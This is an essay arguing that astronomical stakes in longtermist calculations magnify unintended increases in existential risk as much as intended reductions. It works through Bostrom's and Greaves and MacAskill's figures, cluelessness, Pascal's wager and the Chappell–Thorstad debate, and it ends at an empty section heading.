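# Why astronomical stakes magnify unintended effects as much as intended ones

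## The argument from the size of the future

Some philosophers hold that lowering the chance of human extinction, even by a tiny amount, does more good than almost anything else people could do with the same money or effort, because so many people might live in the future. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and if humanity lasts for even a small part of that time, the people not yet born will far outnumber the eight billion alive today. An early extinction would prevent all of those lives. The argument is part of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's important choices.

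One reply to the argument is that an action meant to prevent a catastrophe can, as a side effect, make one more likely, and the accidental increase in risk puts the same future at stake as the intended decrease. How much this weakens the argument depends on how its calculations work.

### Expected value and existential catastrophe

The sums use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) explains the idea with a lottery ticket. If a ticket has a 1% chance of winning £300, its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3. Someone who buys one ticket for £2 will probably lose the £2, but someone who buys many thousands at that price will almost certainly come out ahead. Bad outcomes count too. If the same ticket also carried a 1% chance of a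 £400 fine, its expected value would fall to minus £1, and nobody should want it even for free. The same method applies to lives, so a 1% chance of saving 300 people counts as saving three.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. People can survive the second kind. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom's examples include a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and one that reaches the height of its technological powers in some hopelessly bad form.

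Bostrom thinks such events are so bad mainly because of the future they destroy. He illustrates this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation could continue after the first, perhaps for a very long time, but not after the second.

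To turn this into arithmetic, Bostrom has to make the moral assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who cares about how well people's lives go, but sees no value in bringing more people into existence, will not accept the totals that follow.

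### Bostrom's calculation

The first version keeps humanity on Earth. One billion people living here for one billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). At roughly a hundred years each, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some action lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. So:

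10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The action has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people for certain. As Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, this holds only if the cut in risk is absolute, meaning that it lowers the probability by a fixed amount, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. If the action instead removed one hundred-millionth of an existing 10% risk, its expected value would be ten times smaller.

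Bostrom's second version allows for space settlement and for minds that run on computers. Here the lower bound on the future is 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom concedes that this may be wrong and gives it a mere 1% chance of being right. The cut in risk shrinks as well, to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The inputs then give:

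10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's paper values the cut in risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰), but its stated inputs yield a figure ten billion times larger. The discrepancy doesn't weaken the argument, since 10²⁰ lives already exceeds anything an ordinary good could offer. The advice is the same with either figure, which suggests that the conclusion depends only loosely on the exact number.

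Bostrom suggests from these sums that one might rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above any ordinary good that is certain to be achieved, such as saving a billion lives. The paper also proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as an aid to setting priorities and says it has no absolute validity.

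### Lives per hundred dollars

Bostrom's cuts in risk are hypothetical, whereas Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put prices on real projects and compare them with a good charity. They first estimate the number of future people. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, they expect around 10¹⁴ more lives. If it spreads through the Solar System, the figure is 10²⁷, and through the Milky Way 10³⁶, even without digital minds. The largest scenario dominates the expected total. A credence of only 0.01% in the Milky Way case adds 10³² lives, so how someone divides the rest of their credence hardly matters.

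Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ future people, a figure they regard as cautious. They recognise that a sceptic may object to a case built on small credences in galactic settlement, so they repeat every calculation with 10¹⁸ people and with 10¹⁴. Greaves and colleagues derive the 10¹⁴ figure differently, from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years with ten billion people in each century.

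The argument from the size of the future works only if people can affect that future, and most effects of most actions fade. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind pushes the ball back and forth, and no single gust matters for long unless it drops the ball into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is such a hole, so an action that changes the probability of extinction has an effect that does not fade.

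Asteroid detection is the clearest worked example. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for large objects on course to hit Earth, and had spent $71 million on it by 2012. The assumptions about risk come from *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021), which puts the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits Earth in a given century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Suppose that such an impact has a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would reduce that danger by 5%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a cut in extinction risk of about one in three billion, or roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100 spent. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, each $100 saved about 500 million lives in expectation.

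For the comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough ceiling on what the same money can do in the near future. Their estimates for four uses of $100, in expected lives or the equivalent, are these:

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, already done | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
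| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Every project beats bed nets in the first two columns, usually by an enormous margin, but two of the four do worse than bed nets in the last column. The inputs also differ in quality. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids arrive from the record of past impacts. For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such cases. Even the asteroid row relies on a figure that Newberry calls a place-holder, the one-twentieth benefit from early warning.

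A figure of fourteen cents per life also circulates. Thorstad attributes it to Greaves and MacAskill as their estimate for early asteroid detection, and compares it with the several thousand dollars it costs to save a life with bed nets. The figure is not among the asteroid estimates in their 2021 working paper. Dividing $100 by the lives in the table's first row gives 20 cents per life with 10¹⁸ future people, a minute fraction of a cent with 10²⁴, and $2,000 with 10¹⁴. Fourteen cents is therefore close to the result for the middle population estimate, which is a million times smaller than the main one. The table's figures come from the 2021 text; the essay has since become a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

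Newberry's estimate of the value of the asteroid search depends mostly on the assumed size of the future population. Newberry puts the cost of the search at $600 million, which includes more recent spending. If humanity stays on Earth, saving a life costs about $18,000, several times the price of saving one with bed nets. If humanity fills the Solar System, a single dollar saves around 500 million lives, even though the programme and the asteroids are the same.

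Sums with this many zeros are also easy to get wrong. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, estimates that the same survey would cost about $7 per life saved, using a low estimate of 10¹³ future people. But the inputs given there, a $70 million programme, one impact in 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an impact causes extinction, give about $42,000 per life. That would make the survey much less cost-effective than bed nets on that population estimate, though it would be more cost-effective if the assumed future population were large enough.

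### Side effects and cluelessness

Each of these projects has an intended effect, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that it aims at and achieves. It may also have an unintended effect, the net increase in that probability that it causes in other ways. (If the side effects help, the net increase is negative.) The asteroid search may have such an unintended effect. Thorstad mentions the worry that research on detecting asteroids leads to research on deflecting them, and that the means of deflection are more dangerous than the asteroids they would remove, since they could also be used to push an asteroid onto a collision course.

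Leaving such remote consequences out of the decision because nobody can know them treats two kinds of ignorance as one. Greaves separated the two in a 2016 paper.

Simple cluelessness means that we don't know an action's remote effects and have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad on balance. For example, someone helps a stranger across the road and holds up a driver for ten seconds. The driver gets home slightly later, a couple conceives a different child, and after some centuries the whole population consists of different people. One of them may be a tyrant, but a tyrant would have been just as likely if the stranger had crossed alone, so the possibilities cancel out and the expected value of helping does not change. Thorstad accepts that everyday acts may change who exists to this extent, but adds that they need not change how valuable the future is.

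We face complex cluelessness when we have real reasons to expect both good and bad remote effects from an action, but no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets are an example. Children who survive malaria grow up, work and have children of their own. That could make a country richer and better able to cope with disasters, but it could also strain scarce resources or speed up the spread of dangerous technologies. These are specific mechanisms with some evidence behind them, and their effects won't necessarily cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly leave the long-run consequences of bed nets out of their comparison. They do consider several forms of cluelessness as objections to their whole argument and, according to Thornley's short account of the paper, *Summary*, conclude that none defeats it.

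Bostrom, too, knows that actions can move the risk in both directions. In the abstract of the 2013 paper he refers to reductions in "net existential risk", and in the text he notes that saving a billion lives would itself change the total risk, for better or worse, by an amount that almost certainly matters more than the billion lives do. But the calculations include no term for unintended effects. The 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's first sum and the 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent on finding asteroids are each a single favourable shift in probability. Even *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post that questions the argument, uses the same form, multiplying 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of risk removed per dollar by 1.40 × 10⁵² lives. Treating any of these products as the value of the action assumes that the action's unintended effect on the same probability is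 zero, or small compared with the intended one.

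## Why the size of the future cannot decide the sign

Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe if nobody takes a given action. Let V, the multiplier, be the difference in value between a future without such a catastrophe and a future with one, counted in lives for simplicity. Without the action, the expected loss from catastrophe is p × V. The action lowers the probability by its intended effect, a, and raises it by its unintended effect, u, so the expected loss becomes (p − a + u) × V. The action therefore changes the expected value of the future by V(a − u).

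An action can also do good that has nothing to do with catastrophes, such as curing people who are ill today. Call that near-term benefit s. The total change in expected value is then:

s + V(a − u)

The starting risk p cancels out, because a and u are absolute changes in probability. Someone who puts the risk this century at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% will get the same answer if they agree on the other four variables.

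V is positive whenever a future without a catastrophe is better than a future with one. Multiplying a number by a positive V can change its size but not its sign. The long-run term V(a − u) is therefore a gain if a is larger than u and a loss if u is larger than a, and a bigger future makes either one bigger. Learning which is larger requires evidence about a and u, which an estimate of how many people might one day live doesn't provide.

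### A worked example

Suppose a medical research programme saves 100 lives in the near term (s = 100) and lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a hundred million (a = 10⁻⁸). Let V be 10¹⁶ lives, as in Bostrom's first calculation. If the programme has no side effects, its long-run term is 100 million lives, the same as Bostrom's result.

Suppose the research also spreads techniques that somebody could misuse. If misuse raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, the long-run term falls to 10¹⁶ × 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 50 million lives. The programme is half as good as it looked but still very good. If misuse instead raises the probability by 2 × 10⁻⁸, the long-run term is −10⁸, a loss of 100 million lives. A larger future would increase this loss. If V were 10²⁰, ten thousand times Bostrom's first estimate, the loss would be 10¹², or a trillion lives.

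These are the totals for several sizes of the future, with the 100 near-term lives included:

| V, in lives | u = 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ | u = 10⁻⁸ | u = 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 100.5 | 100 | 99 |
| 10¹⁰ | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 10¹² | 5,100 | 100 | −9,900 |
| 10¹⁶ | about 50 million | 100 | about −100 million |
| 10²⁰ | about 500 billion | 100 | about −1 trillion |

We can compare u and a more easily by writing the long-run term as V × a × (1 − u/a). The usual calculations give only V × a. The fraction u/a is the effect ratio, and it determines how much of that figure remains. Half remains at a ratio of 0.5, and a tenth remains at 0.9. At a ratio of 2, the action does as much net harm as the good estimated by the usual calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety was a trillion lives per $100. If the effect ratio of that spending were 1.1, the same $100 would instead lead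 to the loss of 100 billion lives in expectation.

This is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic. If 10⁻⁸ is the net reduction in risk, after subtracting every side effect, then the action is worth 100 million lives on Bostrom's assumptions. But multiplying a project's hoped-for effect by 10¹⁶ gives no reason to believe that the project lowers the risk at all.

### The break-even size of the future

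In the last column of the table, the programme raises the risk of catastrophe on balance, yet it is still worth having when V is small. The total reaches zero at a size of the future that we can call V*:

V* = s / (u − a)

For this programme, the added risk outweighs the 100 lives saved now only if more than 100 / 10⁻⁸, or ten billion, lives are at stake. That is not much more than the number of people alive today, so the risk to the present population alone would come close to outweighing the lives saved. A person could reject the programme without having any opinion about the far future.

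Rearranging the formula gives the most net risk that a near-term benefit could justify, which is s / V. If V is 10¹⁶, saving a billion lives could justify raising the probability of catastrophe by at most one in ten million. If V is 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the limit is one in 10¹⁵.

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* is about choices of this kind, in which one option promises great benefits to humanity but might destroy civilisation. One of its historical cases is the decision to test the first nuclear weapon during the Second World War. Some physicists suspected the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They resolved the question by working out the physics, which meant studying u. They already knew the loss would be immense, and an exact figure for V would have helped only if a small risk had remained after their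 calculations.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a programme that speeds science up by a year. This brings large near-term benefits, but in the model it also adds a year to the time humanity spends in a dangerous period. The paper uses two forecasts of the annual risk of extinction in that period: 0.00016% from superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and 0.00385% from experts in the relevant fields. It then calculates a break-even value, which is how valuable the next era of history would have to be for the extra risk to cancel the benefits. The experts' figure is about 24 times the superforecasters' figure, so if nothing else changed, switching to the experts' figure would divide the break-even value by about 24. A disagreement about u therefore changes the answer as much as an equally large disagreement about the size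 of the future.

The same model allows for an intended effect, since better science might make extinction less likely. The programme would have to lower the annual risk by about 2% to offset the extra dangerous year fully. If it lowers the risk by only 0.26%, it offsets roughly an eighth of the damage, and the paper reports that the break-even value rises by about 17%. The simple formula above gives a rise of about 15%. A programme that lowered the annual risk by more than about 2% would reduce the risk of extinction on balance, so it would have no such break-even point and a larger future would only count in its favour.

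The formula also works for actions that do harm in the near term and good in the long term. Spending $100 on the asteroid search instead of bed nets saves 0.025 fewer lives in the near term, so s is −0.025. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the search has no harmful side effects, it beats bed nets once the future holds more than 5 × 10¹³ people, which is half of their lowest estimate. If side effects cancel nine-tenths of the reduction in risk, the break-even point rises to 5 × 10¹⁴, which is above their lowest estimate. If side effects add more risk than the search removes, the search is worse than bed nets however large the future is.

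### What the multiplier still does

V matters a great deal to a decision even though it cannot determine the sign of the long-run term. In the example, the 100 near-term lives outweigh the long-run term only if a and u differ by less than 100 / 10¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁴. Since a is 10⁻⁸, the two effects would have to match to within one part in a million. If V were 10²⁰, they would have to match to within one part in ten billion.

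Such a close match is very unlikely. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes on reducing suffering, makes a related point in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014). He imagines someone who has studied a charity for many years and lists every consideration for and against it in a spreadsheet. If one entry slightly favors one side, the sum will not be zero unless other entries cancel it exactly. Simple cluelessness can justify an estimate of zero, but much further study will probably change that estimate. For anyone who accepts astronomical values of V, then, the near-term benefits of an action will hardly ever decide whether it is right.

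A large V also makes mistakes more harmful. In the example, the result is a gain of 50 million lives if u is 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a loss of 100 million if u is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody can measure such a small difference in u by watching what happens. Nick Szabo's *Beware Pascal's Scams* criticizes low probabilities of this sort in general, because people usually derive them from poor information. When the estimate of a is a guess, an overlooked side effect can easily be as large as the intended effect.

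For the same reason, a large V makes it more valuable to find out the sign before acting. Suppose the people running the medical programme think u has an 80% chance of being 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a 20% chance of being 2 × 10⁻⁸. Their average estimate of u is 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, so going ahead at once is worth about 20 million lives in expectation. If they could learn the true value first, they would go ahead only if u were the smaller value, and the plan would be worth 80% of 50 million, or 40 million lives. The information is worth the difference, which is 20 million lives, or 200 billion if V is 10²⁰.

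This seems to justify spending almost anything on research into a possible catastrophe. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, sees that as a problem for anyone who thinks existential risks are urgent. If the possible harm is immense, we always have a strong reason to investigate further, and there is no obvious point at which some other need becomes more important. Each risk then acts like a black hole that swallows all our time and money. Munthe considers two solutions. One is to look for an option that is "good enough" by some absolute standard, and to treat further precaution as much harder to justify once we have it. The other is to set limits in advance on how long an investigation will last and what it may cost, because in practice people rarely start open-ended projects and rarely end the ones they start. Munthe slightly prefers the limits, and accepts that they will be somewhat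 arbitrary.

The formula suggests a further limit, at least in some cases. Research takes time, and if the programme really would lower the risk of catastrophe, waiting does harm that V multiplies too. In the example, investigating first doubles the plan's expected value from 20 million to 40 million lives. So if the delay would destroy more than half of the programme's long-run benefit, the managers should go ahead without investigating. That threshold is the same whether V is 10¹⁶ or 10²⁰. Munthe's worry is still serious where more research would sacrifice only money or convenience, because a large enough V makes those sacrifices look trivial. But even money has other uses that could affect the risk of catastrophe, and V would multiply those effects as well.

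### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If an action raises the risk of catastrophe on balance, the long-run term is negative for every positive V, however large. This holds even when the probabilities aren't tiny, so it differs from the more familiar complaint that arguments from astronomical stakes rely on tiny probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people are right to be wary of anyone who claims that the future is so vast that we can more or less ignore the probability of affecting it. The post adds that we routinely act on one-in-a-million risks, and that probabilities of that size shouldn't trouble us. An action that was meant to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but also unintentionally raised it by two, would have the same problem as the medical programme and would do harm even though its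 probabilities are large.

V still affects what people should choose. When u is twice a, the medical programme is worth having if the future holds a billion lives but not if it holds a trillion. V also affects how much near-term good people should give up for a real reduction in risk, and how much they should spend to find out whether the reduction is real.

The effect ratio alone determines the sign of the long-run term, but the term's size is V × a × (1 − u/a), which depends on all three quantities. The medical programme, for example, has a ratio of 0.5, while a second project has a better ratio of 0.1 but an intended effect of only 10⁻¹². With V at 10¹⁶, the medical programme is worth 50 million lives and the second project 9,000, so someone who ranked projects by ratio alone would pick the much worse one.

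The argument does not imply that u equals a. An action's harmful side effects might be negligible, or its side effects might even reduce the risk further, in which case u is negative and the usual calculation understates the action's value. Not knowing u is no evidence that it cancels a. Nor does the argument generally favour doing nothing. If the effect ratio of the medical programme is 0.5, turning it down loses 50 million lives in expectation, and a larger future increases that loss. The argument shows only that the size of the future is no reason to neglect the comparison between u and a.

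### Earlier statements of the argument

Bostrom's 2013 paper already contains part of this idea. Its phrase "net existential risk" describes the quantity a − u taken over everything an action does, and V does not appear in its maxipok rule. Bostrom uses the size of the future to justify setting near-term benefits aside. After that, the options can be ranked only by their probabilities, and an action that raises the risk on balance fails by Bostrom's own standard.

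Tomasik's essay comes closer to stating this directly. It responds to people who compare the number of lives that exist now with the number that might exist later, and claim that work on the far future is 10³⁰ times as important as work on present problems. Tomasik objects that "everything we do now may affect the whole far future", and adds that the effects may be good or bad. The huge number therefore does not apply only to projects aimed at the future. The essay is mainly about how much charities can differ from one another, which is a separate question from whether a given project does more good than harm.

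Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) state the symmetry most clearly in *Counterproductive altruism*. They examine the claim that the best charities do many times more good than average ones, and argue that the reasons given for it "can also apply in support of a negative (or 'left') heavy tail", meaning a group of interventions that do enormous harm. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, accepts that the stakes may be large enough to make a focus on the long term defensible, but argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfiring.

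## The view that high stakes count unless an equally credible harm opposes them

Some philosophers accept that V multiplies harms and benefits alike, but still expect the benefits of work on existential risk to far outweigh the harms. They think we usually have good reason to expect a project's intended effect, and no comparable reason to expect an unintended effect of the same size.

Astronomers search for large asteroids, and if they find one on a collision course, people have time to deflect it or to store food. Physicists and engineers can check each of those steps. The search might also raise the risk of extinction in some way nobody has foreseen, or lower it, perhaps by training people who later notice a different danger. Unless we have a reason to think the bad surprises are more likely or larger than the good ones, they cancel in expectation and the intended effect remains. On this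 view, we should give weight to a harm only when somebody explains how the action would cause it.

The way people choose projects gives this view some support. They pick a project because they think it will lower the risk, and they reject those that have no plausible way to do so. Nobody picks a project for its unknown side effects, so without further information we might expect those to help about as often as they hurt. Greaves and MacAskill rely on a similar idea. They ask whether funding AI safety might make AI safer, as intended, rather than whether it might happen to lead to the birth of some unusually good or bad person centuries from now. They think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no likelier than making things worse.

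That comparison considers only how likely the two results are, but their sizes matter too. Suppose a safety project has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, a 20% chance of raising it by 4 × 10⁻⁸, and a 20% chance of doing nothing. Success is three times as likely as backfire, but the expected reduction, a, is 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the expected increase, u, is 0.8 × 10⁻⁸. The effect ratio is therefore about 1.3, and the project does harm on balance. A defender needs to argue both that backfires are less likely than successes and that they aren't much larger.

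### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before anyone calculated the value of preventing extinction. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that someone who is unsure whether God exists should try to believe anyway, because believing requires little sacrifice and brings an infinite reward if God exists. Denis Diderot replied in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. If the Christian God punishes Muslims and the Muslim God punishes Christians, Pascal's reasoning seems to give grounds both for and against each religion.

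This is the many-gods objection, and a critic can also invoke gods that nobody worships. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, imagines a god who sends believers to hell and sinners to heaven for amusement, and another who punishes every believer not named Carol.

Infinite rewards make the objection hard to settle. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who has written on the wager, points out that infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Someone who takes up religion only if a coin lands heads has the same infinite expectation as someone who takes it up at once. By the same arithmetic, a god with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing matters as much as a god with an even chance, so comparing their probabilities doesn't help.

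Let p be the probability of a god who rewards belief, q the probability of a god who punishes it, and R the finite size of both the reward and the punishment. Believing changes the expected value by R(p − q), which has the same form as V(a − u), so the punishing god cancels the wager only if it is as probable as the rewarding one. If p and q are both 1%, the wager is worth nothing, whatever R is. If p is 1% and q is one in a million, the punishing god removes only a ten-thousandth of the wager's value.

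A critic might try to make up the difference by naming thousands of punishing gods, since their probabilities add up. But a defender can name rewarding gods just as quickly. Thorstad calls this the naming game, and thinks that a good answer to the objection, if there is one, will depend on how likely the claims are relative to each other.

The objection is different from the complaint that some probabilities are too small to act on, though the two are easily confused. People who make that complaint usually want to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The choice makes a large practical difference. The whole Spaceguard Survey cut the risk of extinction by about one in three billion, which is below Condorcet's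 and Borel's thresholds but far above Monton's. A $100 share of the survey cut the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is exactly Monton's threshold.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that $1 billion of AI safety work has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They add that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a cycle helmet against a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Any probability threshold for ignoring benefits applies to harms too. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe must also ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. Ignoring tiny probabilities could therefore remove the long-run term from an action's expected value entirely, but it gives no reason to think that term is negative. The many-gods objection, by contrast, works at any probability, as long as the opposing god is likely enough.

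### One credible model

The best-known recent defence of high stakes, Richard Yetter Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), argues that a single credible model with enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous, even if the model is probably wrong. Suppose we are 99% confident that the future will hold 10¹¹ more lives, and give a 1% chance to a model that predicts 10²⁴. The expected number is about 10²², and almost all of it comes from the model we think is wrong. To show that the stakes are low, someone would have to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely.

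Chappell mainly criticizes Thorstad's earlier work on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Unless something like it is true, preventing one catastrophe only gains humanity a little time before the next. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell replies that a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a large effect on expected value.

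Chappell holds that high stakes count "unless one inverts the high stakes in a way that cancels out" the original possibility. He doesn't expect this to happen often, and says in a footnote that many projects could do vast good without a comparable risk of vast harm. When a commenter asked whether a 1% chance of extreme stakes was really sufficient, Chappell replied that it is enough to establish the stakes considered by themselves, but not the net stakes, because other possibilities might outweigh or cancel them. So the credible model establishes a large V but doesn't settle a − u.

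If high stakes count, they also count in models on which a project does harm. Suppose we are 99% confident in a model on which a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, and 1% confident in one on which it raises that probability by 2 × 10⁻⁶. In expectation, the project raises the probability by about 10⁻⁸, even though the second model is almost certainly wrong. This doesn't refute Chappell, whose exception allows for such cases, but defenders of the view have to look for credible models of severe backfire as carefully as for credible models of a huge future.

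Chappell uses a similar argument against cluelessness. We may give some credence to models on which nobody can tell how present actions affect the far future, and some to models on which good government tends to help and nuclear war tends to hurt. The first models give us no reason to prefer one action to another, so we should act on the second. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this fails if our expectations are too imprecise for a slight advantage to break the tie. Chappell's argument also requires that the reverse expectation, that good government tends to hurt, have little credibility. That seems right for good government and nuclear war, but a project's backers would have to show the same for their project.

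### Chappell, Thorstad and the burden of proof

In Thorstad's reply, the "nontrivial probability gambit" means giving a bold claim a probability that isn't tiny, without much new evidence, and then relying on an enormous payoff to justify acting on it. To show the problem, Thorstad invents a rival forecast, the "time of carols", in which all future people are captives forced to hear Christmas music for ever. If we gave that hypothesis a 1% probability, it would dominate our plans. The sensible response is to call it absurd, and Thorstad would give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰.

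Thorstad doesn't think the time of perils hypothesis is as silly as that. But the versions that produce the largest values combine several strong claims. The risk of existential catastrophe must be around 10–20% this century, fall within a few centuries to a level perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 times lower, and then stay there for a million or a billion years. Countless other detailed stories about the long-term future compete with this one, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad concludes that a tiny probability is the default for any such story, and that anyone who assigns a higher one has to argue for it.

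Chappell answered in the comments on Thorstad's post that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He added that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works, and that Thorstad's published paper had argued for "probably false" rather than "negligible". Chappell is right that these differ. A hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true is probably false, but replacing certainty with 10% divides the expected value by only ten. Chappell says that the original post didn't try to settle whether the true figure is nearer to 10% or to 10⁻¹⁵.

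They also disagree about who has to argue first. Chappell denies that either side's starting probabilities are justified by default, and holds that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer a reason. Another participant in the discussion offered one, arguing that people generally want humanity to survive and so have a lasting motive to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is working towards a time of carols. This is the kind of argument Thorstad asked for, because it gives a mechanism. It makes a fall in risk quite plausible, but gives much less support to the claim that the risk would fall 10,000-fold and stay that low for a million years.

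Asking which view sounds overconfident doesn't settle the matter either. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, imagined one person who gives the time of perils a 10% chance and another who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second sounds wildly overconfident. But when asked for the chance of extinction in some distant century, assuming humanity gets that far, the first has to give a tiny number and sounds just as overconfident. Crisford later withdrew the argument. If the extinction risk in humanity's Nth century is 1/N, no single estimate looks extreme, yet the expected length of the future is infinite.

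The sum is infinite only if the future can run on without limit, and it grows very slowly. Humanity is about 2,000 centuries old, so under Crisford's rule the chance of reaching century N is 2,000/N. If we stop counting when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, the expected future lasts about 17,000 centuries. With ten billion people in each century, that makes 1.7 × 10¹⁴ lives, close to Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. On that lowest estimate, the asteroid search was only twice as good as bed nets, and pandemic preparation was slightly worse than bed nets. A much larger estimate requires space settlement, digital minds or a steeper fall in risk, and each of those needs its own support.

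Thorstad also worries that longtermists make the same move repeatedly, first about the size of the future, then about decision theory, then about competing moral duties. Each use lowers the expected value of their proposals by some orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety, a trillion lives per $100, is about 4 × 10¹³ times their figure for bed nets. If the case depended on six further independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, AI safety would still be 40 times better than bed nets, but a seventh would make it worse. On the estimate of 10¹⁸ future people, four such claims would be enough to make it worse than bed nets.

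These arguments are all about the size of V, or about whether the future is large enough for V to matter, but they can also be applied to u. Thorstad's default then favours existential risk projects, because "this project will cause a catastrophe by some roundabout route" is also a bold claim about the future, and should also get a tiny probability until someone supports it. Chappell gives neither side the burden of proof, which makes it harder for the project's defenders to insist that u is zero until a critic shows otherwise.

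### The firefighter

Two people argued about this in an online discussion of AI safety research, which was mainly about risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. One of them gave the example of a researcher who studies what would happen if a programmer's sign error made a system pursue the opposite of its goal. This person argued that it is surely better for somebody to think about this than for nobody to. The researcher might accidentally publish something dangerous, but every activity has some such risk, and a firefighter who aims a hose at a burning wall doesn't worry that anything could happen if the wall gets wet. On this view, a project with a clear, specific and strong benefit should go ahead unless someone can describe a comparably clear, specific and strong harm, though the people running it must try hard to think of one.

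The critic replied that the harms were specific. Work that reduces one kind of catastrophic suffering might increase another kind or raise the risk of extinction. Publishing a new idea might win cooperation from people with different priorities, or it might draw attention away from more important problems. Until somebody worked through these trade-offs in detail, the critic assumed that reasonable people could disagree about whether the research helps. Both agreed that some research is good on some plausible views and harmless on all the others, while other research is good on some views and bad on others. The firefighter's defender thought most technical safety work was of the first kind, while the critic thought almost none of it was.

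The analogy works because firefighters know a great deal about how water affects burning walls. They also know not to pour water on burning oil, because the water turns to steam and throws the oil into the air. A firefighter who sees that the fire is in a deep-fat fryer has a specific reason to put the hose down, and that reason is no weaker when the building is full of people. People disagree about how much safety research is like spraying a burning wall and how much is like pouring water on burning oil, and nobody has anything like the firefighters' experience to settle it.

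The critic conceded that long chains of cause and effect should perhaps count for less, because they have more places to break and more chances of meeting an opposing effect. This favours the intended effect when its chain is shorter than those leading to unintended effects. Asteroid detection, for example, leads fairly directly to its goal. A grant to train researchers who might one day influence a company's decisions depends on a much longer chain, and its possible harms may come about at least as directly as its benefits.

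### Large benefits against an uncertain future

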